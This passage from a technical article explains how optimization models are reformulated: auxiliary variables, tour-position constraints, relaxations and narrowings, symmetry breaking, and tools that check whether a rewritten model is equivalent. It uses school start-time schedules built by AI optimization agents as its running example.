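
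The peak variable is harder to remove. The agent can set an upper limit on the peak without it, by limiting each of the three groups directly. But to minimize the peak in a linear objective, the model needs some variable to stand for the maximum.

### The order of stops on a tour

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route for a vehicle that leaves a depot, visits every other city once and returns. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the vehicle goes directly from city $i$ to city $j$, and 0 otherwise. Requiring one arrival and one departure at every city doesn't guarantee a single route, because six cities could meet that requirement with two separate triangles.

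Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, compare two classic ways of ruling this out. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson's formulation from 1954 has a constraint for each group of cities that might close up into a loop of its own. With a depot and ten stops, that comes to about a thousand constraints. Miller, Tucker and Zemlin's formulation from 1960 gives each city a position $u_i$ instead. With $n$ cities in total, it requires

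$$u_i - u_j + n\,x_{ij} \le n - 1$$

for every ordered pair of different cities other than the depot. If the vehicle goes from $i$ to $j$, this becomes $u_j \ge u_i + 1$, so positions rise by at least one at each step. A loop that missed the depot would have to keep rising and still return to where it started, which is impossible. If the vehicle doesn't go from $i$ to $j$, the constraint only requires that $u_i$ exceed $u_j$ by no more than $n - 1$. Ten stops need 90 of these inequalities.

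One recovers the tour by dropping the positions and keeping the $x_{ij}$. The smaller model isn't necessarily faster to solve. Robbins and colleagues point out that the 1954 formulation admits fewer fractional solutions, and that a solver can add its constraints as it needs them.

Whether the tour fixes the positions depends on their bounds. Robbins and colleagues set the depot's position to 1 and restrict the others to between 2 and $n$. The positions have to rise by at least one at every step, so each tour has exactly one extension within these bounds, in which $u_i$ is city $i$'s place in the order.

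Without those bounds, the model still gives the right tours, but the positions are only partly determined. On a route with three stops, they could be 2, 3.5 and 5, or 10, 11 and 12. The length of the tour doesn't depend on them, so minimizing it doesn't rule these values out. A program that printed the positions on a driver's sheet could label the last of three stops as stop 12.

### How a solver can report 5,857 students

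In the standard theory, auxiliary variables have no effect on the objective. The 2015 lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* describe the usual procedure, which is to optimize over the larger region and then keep only the original variables. But in the school model, the objective consists entirely of auxiliary variables, which represent figures that people want to see.

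No constraint in the model limits $\ell$ from above. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, a larger $\ell$ makes the objective worse, so the optimal solution has $\ell$ equal to the true peak. Suppose a parent then tells the agent that buses don't matter and that the schools should change as little as possible. The agent can set $\alpha$ to zero. The default schedule is still optimal, but $\ell$ can now be any number from 2,565 upward without changing the objective value. For example, it could be 5,857, the total number of students in the ten schools.

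The table shows how the request affects what the solver may return.

| Request | Best schedule | True peak | Possible values of $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize peak and change, both weights 1 | Default | 2,565 | 2,565 |
| Minimize change only | Default | 2,565 | 2,565 or more |
| Minimize change only (tied with the default) | Default with Balboa at 7:50 | 3,791 | 3,791 or more |
| Minimize change only, with $\ell \le 2{,}500$ | The one the Ortega parent accepted | 2,453 | 2,453 to 2,500 |
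| Maximize peak | All schools at one time | 5,857 | No upper limit |

If the solver minimizes only change and reports 3,791, that could be the true peak of the schedule with Balboa at 7:50 or a loose value for the default schedule. The solver might happen to return the true peak in every test, which would make the fault hard to notice.

The last row is a known modeling error. JuMP's *Extended formulations and the DCP ruleset* illustrates it with a variable $t$ that must be at least $x$ and at least $-x$. Minimizing $t$ gives the absolute value of $x$. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2, its largest absolute value is 2, but maximizing $t$ gives no finite answer.

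The change variables have the same weakness when $\beta$ is zero. Even with positive weights, a solver that stops at a time limit may return a schedule whose auxiliary values are still too high.

These loose values also affect whether the model counts as preserving the objective. With both weights at 1, the default schedule has an objective value of $25.65 + 8.5 = 34.15$ when $\ell$ is the true peak, and $58.57 + 8.5 = 67.07$ when $\ell$ is 5,857 students. Guns and colleagues require every solution of a reformulation to have the original value, and Robbins and colleagues require the same but allow a consistent rescaling. The school model as written meets neither definition. It does guarantee that the best extension of each schedule has the right value, which is enough for a solver that minimizes with positive weights.

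An agent could satisfy the stricter definitions by also bounding $\ell$ from above. Guns and colleagues do this for a minimum by requiring $m$ to be no larger than any of the three numbers and at least as large as one of them. For the peak, $\ell$ must be no larger than at least one of the three groups. A linear model needs extra binary variables to pick out that group, which adds to the solver's work.

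Sometimes the extra constraints are necessary, because an auxiliary variable left free can give a decision variable the wrong value. Guns and colleagues give an example with a true-or-false variable $b$ that should be true exactly when at most two of three numbers equal 1. A faulty rewriting makes $b$ true exactly when an auxiliary variable $c$ equals the count of ones and $c$ is at most 2. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the count is one, so $b$ should be true. But $c$ can also be 3, which breaks the condition and makes $b$ false. Dropping $c$ doesn't fix the answer, because $b$ belongs to the original problem and keeps its wrong value. The correct version requires $c$ to equal the count in every case, so $c$ has only one possible value.

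The school example would have the same problem if the district signed an extra bus contract exactly when the peak exceeded 2,500 and the model applied that threshold to $\ell$ instead of the true peak. The model could then include the contract for a schedule whose true peak was 2,453.

For figures that the agent only displays, a simpler remedy is to calculate the peak load and average change from the schedule itself and ignore the solver's values for $\ell$ and $c_q$. With ten schools, this takes a few additions. The calculation fits naturally in the step that Drossman and colleagues call solution processing, where a script turns raw output such as $x_{3,2} = 1$ into a readable schedule. They already prompt the agent to report both the limit it imposed and the value the schedule achieved. If the agent took the achieved value from a loose $\ell$, the report could just repeat the limit.

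A wrong figure wouldn't change the scores in their experiment, which depend only on the start times, but it could mislead the person in the conversation. A parent who hears that 5,857 students will start at once may reject a schedule they would otherwise have liked.

In the published Ortega conversation, every peak load and average change matches the schedule it describes. But the agent also made a false claim about schedules it hadn't shown. It told the parent that, with Ortega at 8:40, allowing an average change of up to 20 minutes would not bring the peak below 2,560. Putting Balboa, Everett, Lick and the Transition Training Center at 7:50, Ortega, Galileo and Cobb at 8:40, and the other three schools at 9:30 gives an average change of 17.5 minutes and a peak of 2,406. A peak of 2,560 is the lowest possible under a 16-minute limit, which the agent had also tried, so perhaps that limit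 was still in the model. Recalculating the figures for the displayed schedule would not have caught this mistake.

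## Reformulations that add or remove decisions

Adding a peak variable or a set of tour positions attaches extra numbers to each decision without changing which decisions the model allows. But many of the edits an agent makes during a conversation remove schedules from the model, admit points that aren't schedules, or, in a few cases, do both.

### Liberti's four types

Liberti (2008), in *Reformulations in Mathematical Programming*, sorts changes to a model into exact reformulations, narrowings, relaxations and approximations. The definitions of exact reformulation and narrowing rely on a rule $\varphi$ that converts any feasible point of the new problem $Q$ into a feasible point of the original problem $P$. For a model with auxiliary variables, the rule is just to drop them.

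In an exact reformulation, $\varphi$ turns every optimum of $Q$ into an optimum of $P$, and every optimum of $P$ comes from at least one optimum of $Q$. Liberti requires this both for global optima, which are the best points overall, and for local optima, which are at least as good as any nearby feasible point. He calls this type an "opt-reformulation". Liberti, Cafieri and Tarissan also call it an exact reformulation in *Reformulations in Mathematical Programming: A Computational Approach*.

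A model can keep every global optimum and lose nearly all the other schedules. If the agent minimizes only the average change, the default schedule and the same schedule with Balboa moved to 7:50 tie for best at 8.5 minutes. A model containing only those two would have every global optimum, and Liberti would call it a global reformulation, but it would lack the other 59,047 schedules, including the one the Ortega parent accepted. An agent that helps a person choose therefore needs a stricter standard, in which the model's projection equals $S$ and every schedule keeps its original value. The agent can then change the objective later and still compare every schedule.

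In a narrowing, every global optimum of $Q$ still maps to a global optimum of $P$, but some of $P$'s optima may have no counterpart in $Q$. Suppose the agent minimizes only the peak load. Thirty-six schedules reach the minimum of 1,987. Swapping everyone at one of the three start times with everyone at another leaves the peak unchanged, so the agent can require Galileo to start at 7:50 without raising the minimum. This requirement leaves 12 of the 36 schedules.

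A relaxation contains all the feasible points of $P$ and some others, so its best value is at least as good as the original's and bounds it. For example, if each school could split its students evenly among the three slots, every slot would hold $5{,}857 / 3 \approx 1{,}952.3$ students, the lowest possible peak. So no real schedule has a peak below 1,953. Solvers use bounds like this throughout a search to discard groups of solutions that can't beat the best one found so far.

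An approximation is one model from a sequence that converges on $P$ or on one of the other types. For example, the agent could replace the largest of three loads $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

$$\left(a^p + b^p + c^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which approaches the largest load as $p$ grows. Liberti warns that an approximation's answer may be arbitrarily far from the optimum, although in practice it is usually good. For the ten schools, even $p = 2$ leads to a true peak of 1,987, though it favors only six of the 36 schedules that reach it.

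The guarantees for these four types all concern the model's objective, but the decision-maker wants to do well on $U$. This difference matters most for preference constraints, which fall outside Liberti's scheme. A preference constraint records the agent's guess about what the decision-maker wants, and the decision-maker's best decision may violate it.

### A school without a start time

In one of Drossman and colleagues' tests of code-writing agents, a simulated principal of Everett wanted students spread more evenly over the day and, for comparison, asked the agent to show Everett starting at 9:30. The agent reported that it had moved Everett, greatly increased the weight on spreading students out and allowed larger changes to start times. It then suggested it could also "allow some schools to not be assigned a time", to illustrate how tightly constrained the problem was.

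The simulated principal agreed. In the model's next version, the one-time rule still applied to nine schools, but the agent had rewritten it for McCoppin:

$$\sum_{t \in T} x_{\text{McCoppin},\,t} \le 1.$$

The agent's suggestion hadn't named a school, and Drossman and colleagues describe the choice of McCoppin as arbitrary. With this rule, McCoppin can start at any of the three times or at none. Ignoring the other constraints from the conversation, the model allows $4 \times 3^9 = 78{,}732$ combinations, and 19,683 of them leave McCoppin without a start time. The model still allows every schedule in $S$, so this is a relaxation.

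The paper includes the code but not the resulting schedule. The calculations below are not in the paper either, but follow from its table of enrollments and current start times.

With all ten schools, the lowest possible peak is 1,987. Without McCoppin it is 1,909:

- Galileo and the Transition Training Center share a slot, with 1,856 students.
- Balboa, Muir and Ortega share another, with 1,867.
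- Everett, Lick, Cobb and Lawton share the last, with 1,909.

No lower peak is possible for these nine schools. As before, Galileo can share a slot only with the Transition Training Center if the peak is to stay below 1,987. The other seven schools must then fit into two slots, and the most even split is 1,867 and 1,909.

No schedule in $S$ achieves the apparent saving of 78 students at the peak, because McCoppin's 225 students still have to start at some time. Adding them to this arrangement brings the peak to at least 2,081, which is worse than the 1,987 that was already available.

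The number 1,909 is a valid lower bound, since no real schedule has a lower peak, and the agent had proposed to use it this way, as an illustration. But it's a poor bound, because dividing the number of students by three shows that the peak can't go below 1,953.

The average change causes a different problem. If McCoppin has no start time, its change counts as 0 minutes in the weighted sum and 560 minutes in the absolute value. The agent's code used the weighted sum and divided the total by the number of schools with a start time. The table shows all three versions for the default schedule, with and without McCoppin's start time.

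| Formula for the average change | Complete default schedule | McCoppin without a time |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, divided by ten | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Weighted sum, divided by the schools that have a time (the agent's code) | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Absolute value, divided by ten | 8.5 | 63.5 |

None of the three is right for the last column, which has no right answer until somebody explains what happens to McCoppin. If the school keeps its 9:20 start, a change of 0 minutes is correct, but its students still need buses. If it closes, the lower peak is correct, but 225 children lose their pre-kindergarten. A model that counts neither the students nor the disruption combines the 0-minute change from the first case with the lower peak from the second.

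The choice of formula also affects what the solver does. With the absolute value, leaving McCoppin out carries a penalty of 56 minutes on the average, so the solver would rarely do it at ordinary weights. With the agent's version, the omission adds little or no penalty. Two models could therefore agree on all 59,049 real schedules and still behave very differently after the same careless edit.

The principal's assent didn't change $S$, because no principal has that authority and the assent was too vague to define a new option. The principal had agreed to look at an illustration in which "some schools" had no time, but hadn't agreed to exclude McCoppin or heard what exclusion would mean. Even the school board would have to settle which schools to exclude and what exclusion would mean before it could choose "no start time".

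Exploring impossible arrangements can teach people something, and an agent may do so if it labels the result as a limit and doesn't present it as a schedule. The study's simulated stakeholders are instructed to ask for the full schedule if they receive a partial one. That would expose a missing row for McCoppin, but not a false remark such as "we can get the peak down to 1,909". The most structured agent in the study can't make this mistake, because none of its four functions affects the one-time rule.

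### What "impossible" meant for Everett

The same simulated principal also talked to that more structured agent. After seeing Everett at 9:30, the principal asked whether the average change could be reduced while Everett stayed there. The agent found no schedule that did both and replied that, with Everett fixed at 9:30, the average could not go below 16 minutes.

That's true. Fixing Everett leaves $3^9 = 19{,}683$ schedules. Everett then moves by 90 minutes instead of the default's 10, which raises the lowest possible total from 85 minutes over all of $S$ to 165, and the lowest average from 8.5 to 16.5. So "impossible" here means impossible unless the principal withdraws their own request.

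Liberti, Cafieri and Tarissan define a restriction as a problem in which constants replace some of the variables, and note that this is in general not an exact reformulation. How much a restriction worsens the best achievable result depends on what one measures. Keeping Everett at 9:30 nearly doubles the lowest average change, but the lowest peak remains 1,987, because the district can swap start times among whole groups of schools without affecting the peak.

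The agent handled this well by naming the condition and offering three options: allow slightly more than 16 minutes (another half minute is enough), try Everett at 8:40 (the lowest average is then 11.5 minutes), or limit disruption for particular schools. If the agent had said only that the average couldn't go below 16 minutes, it would have misstated the district's options, and the principal would have had no way to know.

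The agent's instructions make such statements easy to get wrong. When the agent imposes a limit to improve a measure, the limit must be "binding", which the prompt defines as strict enough to eliminate the current schedule. If the last proposal had a peak of 2,453, for instance, the new limit has to be below 2,453. This forces the solver to produce a new schedule, but every such limit also removes at least one real schedule and stays in the model until the agent replaces or removes it. After several turns, a result of "no schedule exists" may reflect the combined effect of earlier requests that the person has partly forgotten.

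Taking a request literally can also remove the best decision. If the Ortega conversation had ended when the agent fixed the school at 7:50, as the parent asked, the parent would have lost more than a fifth of the available value.

An agent can guard against this by keeping preference constraints separate from the definition of $S$ and listing the active ones whenever it reports that something is impossible. It can also remove one constraint, solve again and tell the person how much the objective improves without it.

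But such a list helps only if it matches the code. In the McCoppin conversation, the agent's code also referred to Everett by the wrong number. Everett is seventh in the list of schools, and the agent counted from zero, so it used the number 6. Julia, the language it was writing in, counts from one, so number 6 is Galileo. A constraint meant to hold Everett at 9:30 would have applied to Galileo, which has 1,851 students.

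### Ties that matter to people

Solvers often use branch and bound, which splits the problem into branches and drops a branch once a bound shows that it can't beat the best solution found. This is ineffective for problems with many equivalent solutions, because each branch may contain a copy of the same optimum. In a 2008 talk, Liberti gave the example of a small covering problem with six optimal solutions, all rearrangements of one another. The usual remedy is symmetry breaking, which adds constraints that exclude some of the copies.

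*Automatic Generation of Polynomial Symmetry Breaking Constraints* (Erașcu and Middeke, 2026) defines a symmetry as a reordering of the variables that preserves both feasibility and the objective value. Its smallest example minimizes $x + y$ subject to $x + y \ge 1$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The two optimal solutions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Adding the constraint $y \le x$ excludes $(0, 1)$ and keeps the minimum at 1, so the result is a narrowing.

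The constraint loses nothing if $x$ and $y$ represent two identical trucks. But if they represent two nurses and the model is used to schedule Sunday work, the constraint determines which nurse works, even though the model contains no reason to prefer either.

The schools have the same problem. The grouping that gave the lowest peak puts Galileo with Cobb, Balboa with Everett and the Transition Training Center, and the other five schools together. These groups can be matched to the three start times in six ways, all with a peak of 1,987 but with average changes ranging from 16.5 to 71.5 minutes. A model that minimizes only the peak treats all six as the same schedule.

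Now suppose the agent has sped up that model by requiring Galileo to start at 7:50, and the person then asks for less disruption without a higher peak. The best remaining schedule has an average change of 24.5 minutes. The constraint excludes a schedule with an average change of 16.5 minutes, because that one starts Galileo at 8:40. Since a symmetry-breaking constraint that was valid for the old objective may not be valid for a new one, the agent has to remove such constraints whenever the objective changes.

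*On the Complexity of Breaking Symmetry* (2020) calls a set of symmetry-breaking constraints sound if it leaves at least one solution in every class of equivalent solutions, and complete if it leaves at most one. Soundness guarantees more than Liberti's definition of a narrowing, which requires only one optimum to survive. But even a sound set may keep only one solution from each class, and members of a class can differ greatly in ways the objective doesn't measure, as in the schools example.

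Symmetry-breaking constraints don't always speed up the search either. In Liberti's preliminary tests, they cut the search on one problem from 3,321 branches to 269 but lengthened it on another from 573 to 1,300. Erașcu and Middeke got their most reliable gains from small sets of quadratic constraints, while purely linear ones often increased the solver's work. An agent has little reason to add symmetry-breaking constraints to a problem the size of the school example.

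Solvers also remove possibilities on their own, in a simplification stage called presolve. Liberti describes a fixing rule, due to Pierre Hansen, that shows how a step of this kind can work. It applies to problems with 0-or-1 variables, no constraints and a cost made up of terms $q_{ij} x_i x_j$. The rule fixes $x_i$ at 0 if

$$q_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \min(0, q_{ij}) > 0.$$

The left side is the smallest possible increase in the objective from switching $x_i$ on. If it is positive, no optimal solution has $x_i = 1$, so the rule loses no optima. Using $\ge$ instead of $>$ would still lead to an optimal solution, but it could discard others.

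If the model minimizes only the average change, 7:50 and 8:40 tie for Balboa, so a simplification that fixed Balboa at 7:50 would be mathematically correct. But the person would get a schedule with 1,226 more students at the peak for no benefit. To avoid this, the agent can solve first for the lowest average change, then for the lowest peak among the schedules that achieve it.

### Combining several changes

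Agents rarely make only one change, and Liberti gives rules for classifying a chain of them. A chain of exact reformulations is exact. Adding narrowings makes the whole chain a narrowing, adding relaxations makes it a relaxation, and adding any approximation makes it an approximation.

The rules assume that each step is valid for the current model, including all earlier modifications. In Erașcu and Middeke's example, one constraint keeps $(1, 0)$ and excludes $(0, 1)$, and another does the opposite. Each is a valid narrowing of the original problem, but together they exclude both optimal solutions and leave only $(1, 1)$, whose objective value is twice as large. To prevent this, Erașcu and Middeke derive all their constraints from a single scoring function $h$. At least one optimal solution has the highest $h$ among its equivalents, and that solution satisfies every constraint derived from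 $h$.

Liberti's rule for relaxations also needs care, because he treats narrowings as special relaxations. By his own definition, a relaxation contains every feasible point of the original, but a narrowing may remove some. A chain that combines the two still preserves the bound. Suppose the agent minimizes the peak, requires Galileo to start at 7:50 and then allows McCoppin to have no start time. The minimum is 1,909, which is still a correct lower limit for real schedules. But the model now has 26,244 combinations, including 6,561 that aren't schedules, and it omits 39,366 real schedules. The agent could use it to rule out peaks below 1,909, but not to tell anyone what the district can do.

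If any step in the chain adds a preference constraint, there is no longer any guarantee about the person's best decision, however careful the other steps are. It therefore helps to add preference constraints last, to a model that otherwise represents $S$ exactly, so that the agent can withdraw them one at a time.

### Showing more than one good schedule

Because the model's objective differs from $U$, the person's favorite option may rank slightly below the model's optimum. E. Downey Brill and colleagues made this argument about public planning around 1980. They proposed modeling to generate alternatives, which means searching for plans that score nearly as well as the best one but differ from it as much as possible. Energy planners have since used it to find power systems with different mixes of technology at similar cost.

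For the schools, it works as follows. The agent solves the model and records the best value $z^*$ and the start time $t^*(q)$ of each school. It then allows the objective $f$ to be worse by a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ and minimizes the number of schools that keep their earlier time:

$$\min \sum_{q \in Q} x_{q,\,t^*(q)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, z^*, \quad x \in S.$$

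With both weights at 1 and the peak measured in hundreds, the default schedule is the best, at 34.15. Only three of the 59,049 schedules come within 7% of it, and the table lists them with their value to the Ortega parent.

| Schedule | Peak load | Average change (minutes) | Model's objective | $U$ for the Ortega parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2,565 | 8.5 | 34.15 | 0.416 |
| The one the parent accepted | 2,453 | 11.5 | 36.03 | 0.748 |
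| Lowest peak | 1,987 | 16.5 | 36.37 | 0.332 |

The schedule that the parent accepted after eight turns had ranked second in the model from the start. An agent could have reached the parent's maximum immediately by showing all three schedules.

The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Drossman and colleagues built their utility functions around schedules that trade off the same measures as the model. Good schedules for these stakeholders therefore tend to score well. A parent who cared above all about a 7:50 start at Ortega would find nothing useful in the table, since the best schedule with that feature is 29% above the optimum. Generating alternatives can make up for small omissions from the objective, but someone with an unusual priority still has to say so, and the agent has to respond by adding a preference constraint.

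Simonetto (2024), in *Flexible Optimization for Cyber-Physical and Human Systems*, takes the idea further for decisions that several people share. In an office building, each group of occupants can set its own thermostat. The method gives group $i$ a range from $x_i - \beta_i$ to $x_i + \beta_i$, and chooses the midpoints and widths by solving

$$\min_{x,\; \beta \ge 0} \ f(x) - \sum_i w_i \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x_1 + z_1 \beta_1, \dots, x_n + z_n \beta_n) \in X \ \text{ for all } z \in [-1, 1]^n.$$

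Here $f$ is the cost, $X$ is the set of acceptable temperature combinations and $w_i$ is the value of giving group $i$ more freedom. The constraint requires every combination of the groups' choices to be acceptable, so the groups don't have to coordinate, but it can make their ranges narrow. Simonetto also gives a version that allows a small probability of violating the limits so that the groups have more freedom.

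A similar menu is possible for the schools. Starting from the lowest-peak schedule, the district could let Muir, McCoppin and the Transition Training Center each pick any of the three times. The peak would be at most 2,459 students, which would happen if all three picked 8:40. All 27 possible schedules are in $S$ and have peaks below 2,500. But the average change could reach 42.5 minutes, so a district that cared about disruption would have to offer a shorter menu.

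## Checking that a rewritten model still stands for the same decisions

The edit that let McCoppin go without a start time changed one line of code, so a careful reader could spot it. Nobody can check a model with thousands of constraints that way, and several research groups have built software that compares a rewritten model with a trusted reference model. These tools all test whether the two models are "equivalent", but the groups define the word differently. Under some definitions, a model that had lost nearly every schedule in $S$ would still count as equivalent.

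### Seventy bookshelves

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, give the example of a small workshop that makes $x$ desks at a profit of 50 dollars each and $y$ bookshelves at 30 dollars each. Every item takes one hour of machine time. The workshop has 100 hours and can sell at most 70 bookshelves:

$$\max\ 50x + 30y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 100, \quad y \le 70, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

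The best plan is 100 desks and no bookshelves, for 5,000 dollars. An agent could delete the limit of 70 bookshelves and get the same answer, because the best plan includes none. But the model would then allow plans like 20 desks and 80 bookshelves. Counting only whole items, 465 of its 5,151 plans would include more bookshelves than customers will buy.

None of this matters if the owner wants only the highest profit. But suppose she also wants at least three bookshelves for every desk. With the limit, the best plan is 23 desks and 70 bookshelves, for 3,250 dollars. Without it, the solver recommends 25 desks and 75 bookshelves, for a supposed 3,500 dollars, but the workshop can't sell the last five bookshelves.

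An optimization agent adds conditions like hers throughout a conversation, so checking only the current best plan isn't much protection.

### Five definitions of equivalence

The most common check solves both models on the same data and compares their **optimal values**. It would accept the model without the bookshelf limit. It also rejects harmless changes, such as a change of units. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe a purchasing problem whose cheapest plan costs 480 when the model uses dollars and 48,000 when it uses cents. Two models can also have the same optimal value but lead to opposite choices. Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, give the example of choosing $x$ from 0 and 1. Minimizing $x$ and minimizing $1 - x$ both give an optimal value of 0, but the first gives $x = 0$ and the second gives $x = 1$.

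A stricter check compares the sets of optimal solutions. It handles the change from dollars to cents correctly but still accepts the model without the bookshelf limit.

Comparing solutions directly works only if both models use the same variables. *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines **quasi-Karp equivalence**, which requires a rule that converts every optimal solution of the new model into an optimal solution of the original. A computer must be able to find and apply the rule in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). In the tool of the same name, a language model proposes the rule. The software then solves the new model, converts the answer and checks whether the result is feasible and optimal in the original.

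Quasi-Karp equivalence works in only one direction, so the original may have optima that the new model lacks. If the agent minimizes only the average change, a model containing just the default schedule would pass.

EquivaMap also checks only one instance, meaning one set of data, such as the ten San Francisco schools. A 1997 definition by Charles Audet and colleagues makes a similar demand for every instance, but it is hard to verify because it concerns every optimum of every instance. Robbins and colleagues replaced it with a definition that is easier to prove, which they call **constructive reformulation**. Write $F$ and $f$ for the original feasible region and objective, and $F'$ and $f'$ for the new ones. The definition requires a forward map $a$ from $F$ to $F'$, a backward map $b$ from $F'$ to $F$, and a strictly increasing function $g$ such that

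$$f'(a(x)) = g(f(x)) \ \text{ for all } x \in F, \qquad f'(x') = g(f(b(x'))) \ \text{ for all } x' \in F'.$$

The function $g$ allows a change of units, such as $g(v) = 100v$ to convert dollars to cents. These maps must exist for every instance, a fixed rule must convert the original data into the new model's data, and $b$ must run in polynomial time.

The conditions guarantee that $b$ maps an optimum of the new model to an optimum of the original. Suppose $x'$ is optimal in the new model, but some $x$ in $F$ has a lower objective value than $b(x')$. Since $g$ is increasing, $a(x)$ would then have a lower value than $x'$, which contradicts the optimality of $x'$.

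Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's tool, also called SOVER, requires **equal feasible sets with the same ranking**. It rewrites the new model in terms of the original variables and then tests two conditions:

$$x \in F \iff x \in F', \qquad f(x) \le f(y) \iff f'(x) \le f'(y) \ \text{ for all } x, y \in F.$$

If the new model has auxiliary variables, SOVER compares $F$ with its projection. The workshop model without the bookshelf limit fails the first condition.

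### Balboa at 7:50

Constructive reformulation covers every feasible point but doesn't necessarily preserve $S$, because the backward map need not reach every original decision. The examples below aren't in any of the papers, but they follow from the definitions.

Suppose the agent minimizes only the average change, calculated as a weighted sum so that the model needs no auxiliary variables. For Balboa, 7:50 and 8:40 both give a change of 25 minutes, so let the new model forbid 7:50. The forward map moves Balboa from 7:50 to 8:40 and otherwise leaves the schedule unchanged, and the backward map changes nothing. Neither map alters the average change, so the new model meets every mapping condition on this instance. But it omits a third of the schedules in $S$, leaving only $2 \times 3^9 = 39{,}366$.

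The model could leave out far more schedules and still meet the conditions. Robbins and colleagues prove that two models that meet the conditions must have matching sets of objective values. On a single instance, matching sets are also enough, because each map can send a schedule to any schedule in the other model with the matching value. The 59,049 schedules have only 64 distinct average changes, so a model with 64 schedules, one for each value, would also meet the conditions.

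Robbins and colleagues intend their definition for NP-hard problems, which no known method can solve in polynomial time. This excludes the Balboa example, because the average change is easy to minimize by giving each school the nearest standard time.

But the gap remains for hard problems. Suppose the agent minimizes only the peak load. For districts of any size, this amounts to dividing jobs as evenly as possible among three identical machines, which is NP-hard. Suppose the new model also breaks symmetry by requiring Galileo to start at 7:50. The forward map swaps Galileo's slot with the 7:50 slot, which keeps the same peak, and the backward map again changes nothing. The same argument works for one chosen school in any district, so this is a genuine constructive reformulation, and it removes two thirds of $S$.

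The conditions can also let in plans that aren't real options. In the workshop, five bookshelves earn 150 dollars, and so do three desks, which need two hours less. For any plan with more than 70 bookshelves, the backward map can keep exchanging five bookshelves for three desks until the plan is within the limit. The profit stays the same, so the model without the limit meets the mapping conditions too. (The workshop problem is also too easy for the definition's intended scope.)

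The table shows the results for five altered models. The fourth column lists the mapping conditions of constructive reformulation, applied to this instance.

| Altered model | Same optimal value | Same optima | Quasi-Karp | Mapping conditions | Same feasible set and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, with profit in cents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workshop, without the bookshelf limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
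| Least average change, with only the two best schedules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Least average change, with Balboa barred from 7:50 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest peak, with Galileo fixed at 7:50 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The tests are only roughly ordered from weak to strong. Comparing optima rejects the Balboa model, which the mapping conditions accept, while the mapping conditions reject the model with two schedules, even though its optima are all correct. For this reason, Zhu and Xu argue that evaluators should report each relation separately, as "a profile, not a ladder". But only the test in the last column gives the right result for all five models when the decision-maker may want something other than the optimum.

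Two more requirements would fix the constructive definition. First, $b(a(x)) = x$ must hold for every original decision $x$, so that mapping a decision to the new model and back returns the same decision. The Balboa model fails this requirement because a schedule with Balboa at 7:50 comes back with Balboa at 8:40. Second, $b$ must only drop the auxiliary variables, since this is how the agent reads a plan from the solver's output. This rules out exchanging bookshelves for desks. Together with the existing feasibility conditions, these requirements make the projection equal to $S$. Zhu and Xu already include the first requirement in their test for models with auxiliary variables.

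Requiring a one-to-one match between all feasible points would be too strict. Robbins and colleagues note that an older definition of this kind, by Sherali, excludes common rewritings that add variables.

### How FLARE builds a proof

FLARE, Robbins and colleagues' system, uses Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. An AI coding agent receives two formulations and the rule for converting data between them. It writes both as Lean definitions, constructs the forward and backward maps, and tries to prove that the maps meet the conditions. FLARE then checks that the files compile, that the agent has not used Lean's placeholder for an unproved step, and that the proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

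For example, a proof that the model with tour positions is a reformulation of the older traveling salesman model can use a backward map that drops the positions. The proof then covers every possible set of cities, whereas EquivaMap would have to test each set separately.

The team collected 20 problems and 109 formulations in a benchmark, FormulationBench. They ran the comparison on 54 pairs from its 16 NP-hard problems; 42 of the pairs were valid reformulations and 12 were not. They also tested FLARE-NL, which gives a language model the same definition and asks for a verdict without a Lean proof. FLARE, FLARE-NL and EquivaMap all used Anthropic's Opus 5 as their language model.

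| Method | Accuracy | Invalid pairs accepted (of 12) | Valid pairs rejected (of 42) | Seconds per pair | Dollars per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing optimal values | 83.3% | 7 | 2 | 2.1 | – |
| EquivaMap | 81.5% | 5 | 5 | 6.1 | 0.03 |
| FLARE | 100% | 0 | 0 | 410.6 | 1.18 |
| FLARE-NL | 100% | 0 | 0 | 13.9 | 0.05 |

The method that compares optimal values accepted more than half of the invalid models. EquivaMap wrongly rejected models only when converting between solutions required a nonlinear function, because it considers only linear ones. Both methods accepted models that replaced a whole number with a fixed number of decimal digits. These models work on the test data but fail on larger numbers. For example, a planner limited to two digits could never order 100 buses.

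FLARE's perfect score is measured against its own definition of validity. The benchmark counts a pair as valid if it is a constructive reformulation, so a pair labeled valid may still lose decisions that tie with others. Twelve invalid pairs is also a small sample for judging FLARE-NL, whose verdicts aren't backed by proofs. FLARE's acceptances don't depend on the sample in this way, because each comes with a proof.

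FLARE's results also depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Opus 5, it failed to prove one valid pair. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it failed to prove 11, eight of them because it ran out of time. It did not accept any invalid pairs with either model.

### Errors in earlier AI-written models

While preparing the benchmark, Robbins and colleagues found errors in two earlier projects, including EvoCut. EvoCut uses language models to propose cuts, which are extra constraints meant to speed up the solver. A valid cut removes fractional points but no feasible solutions. EvoCut keeps a cut if the optimal value stays the same on a small set of test instances, but this test doesn't guarantee that the cut is valid. Five of its 43 cuts were invalid.

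Three of the five concern the traveling salesman problem. One of them says that, for the depot (city 1) and any two other cities $i$ and $j$, a tour can use at most two of the direct trips among them:

$$x_{1i} + x_{i1} + x_{1j} + x_{j1} + x_{ij} + x_{ji} \le 2.$$

The cut is correct with four or more cities, because three such trips would close a loop and leave the other cities out. But with exactly three cities, that loop is the whole tour, so the cut deletes every solution.

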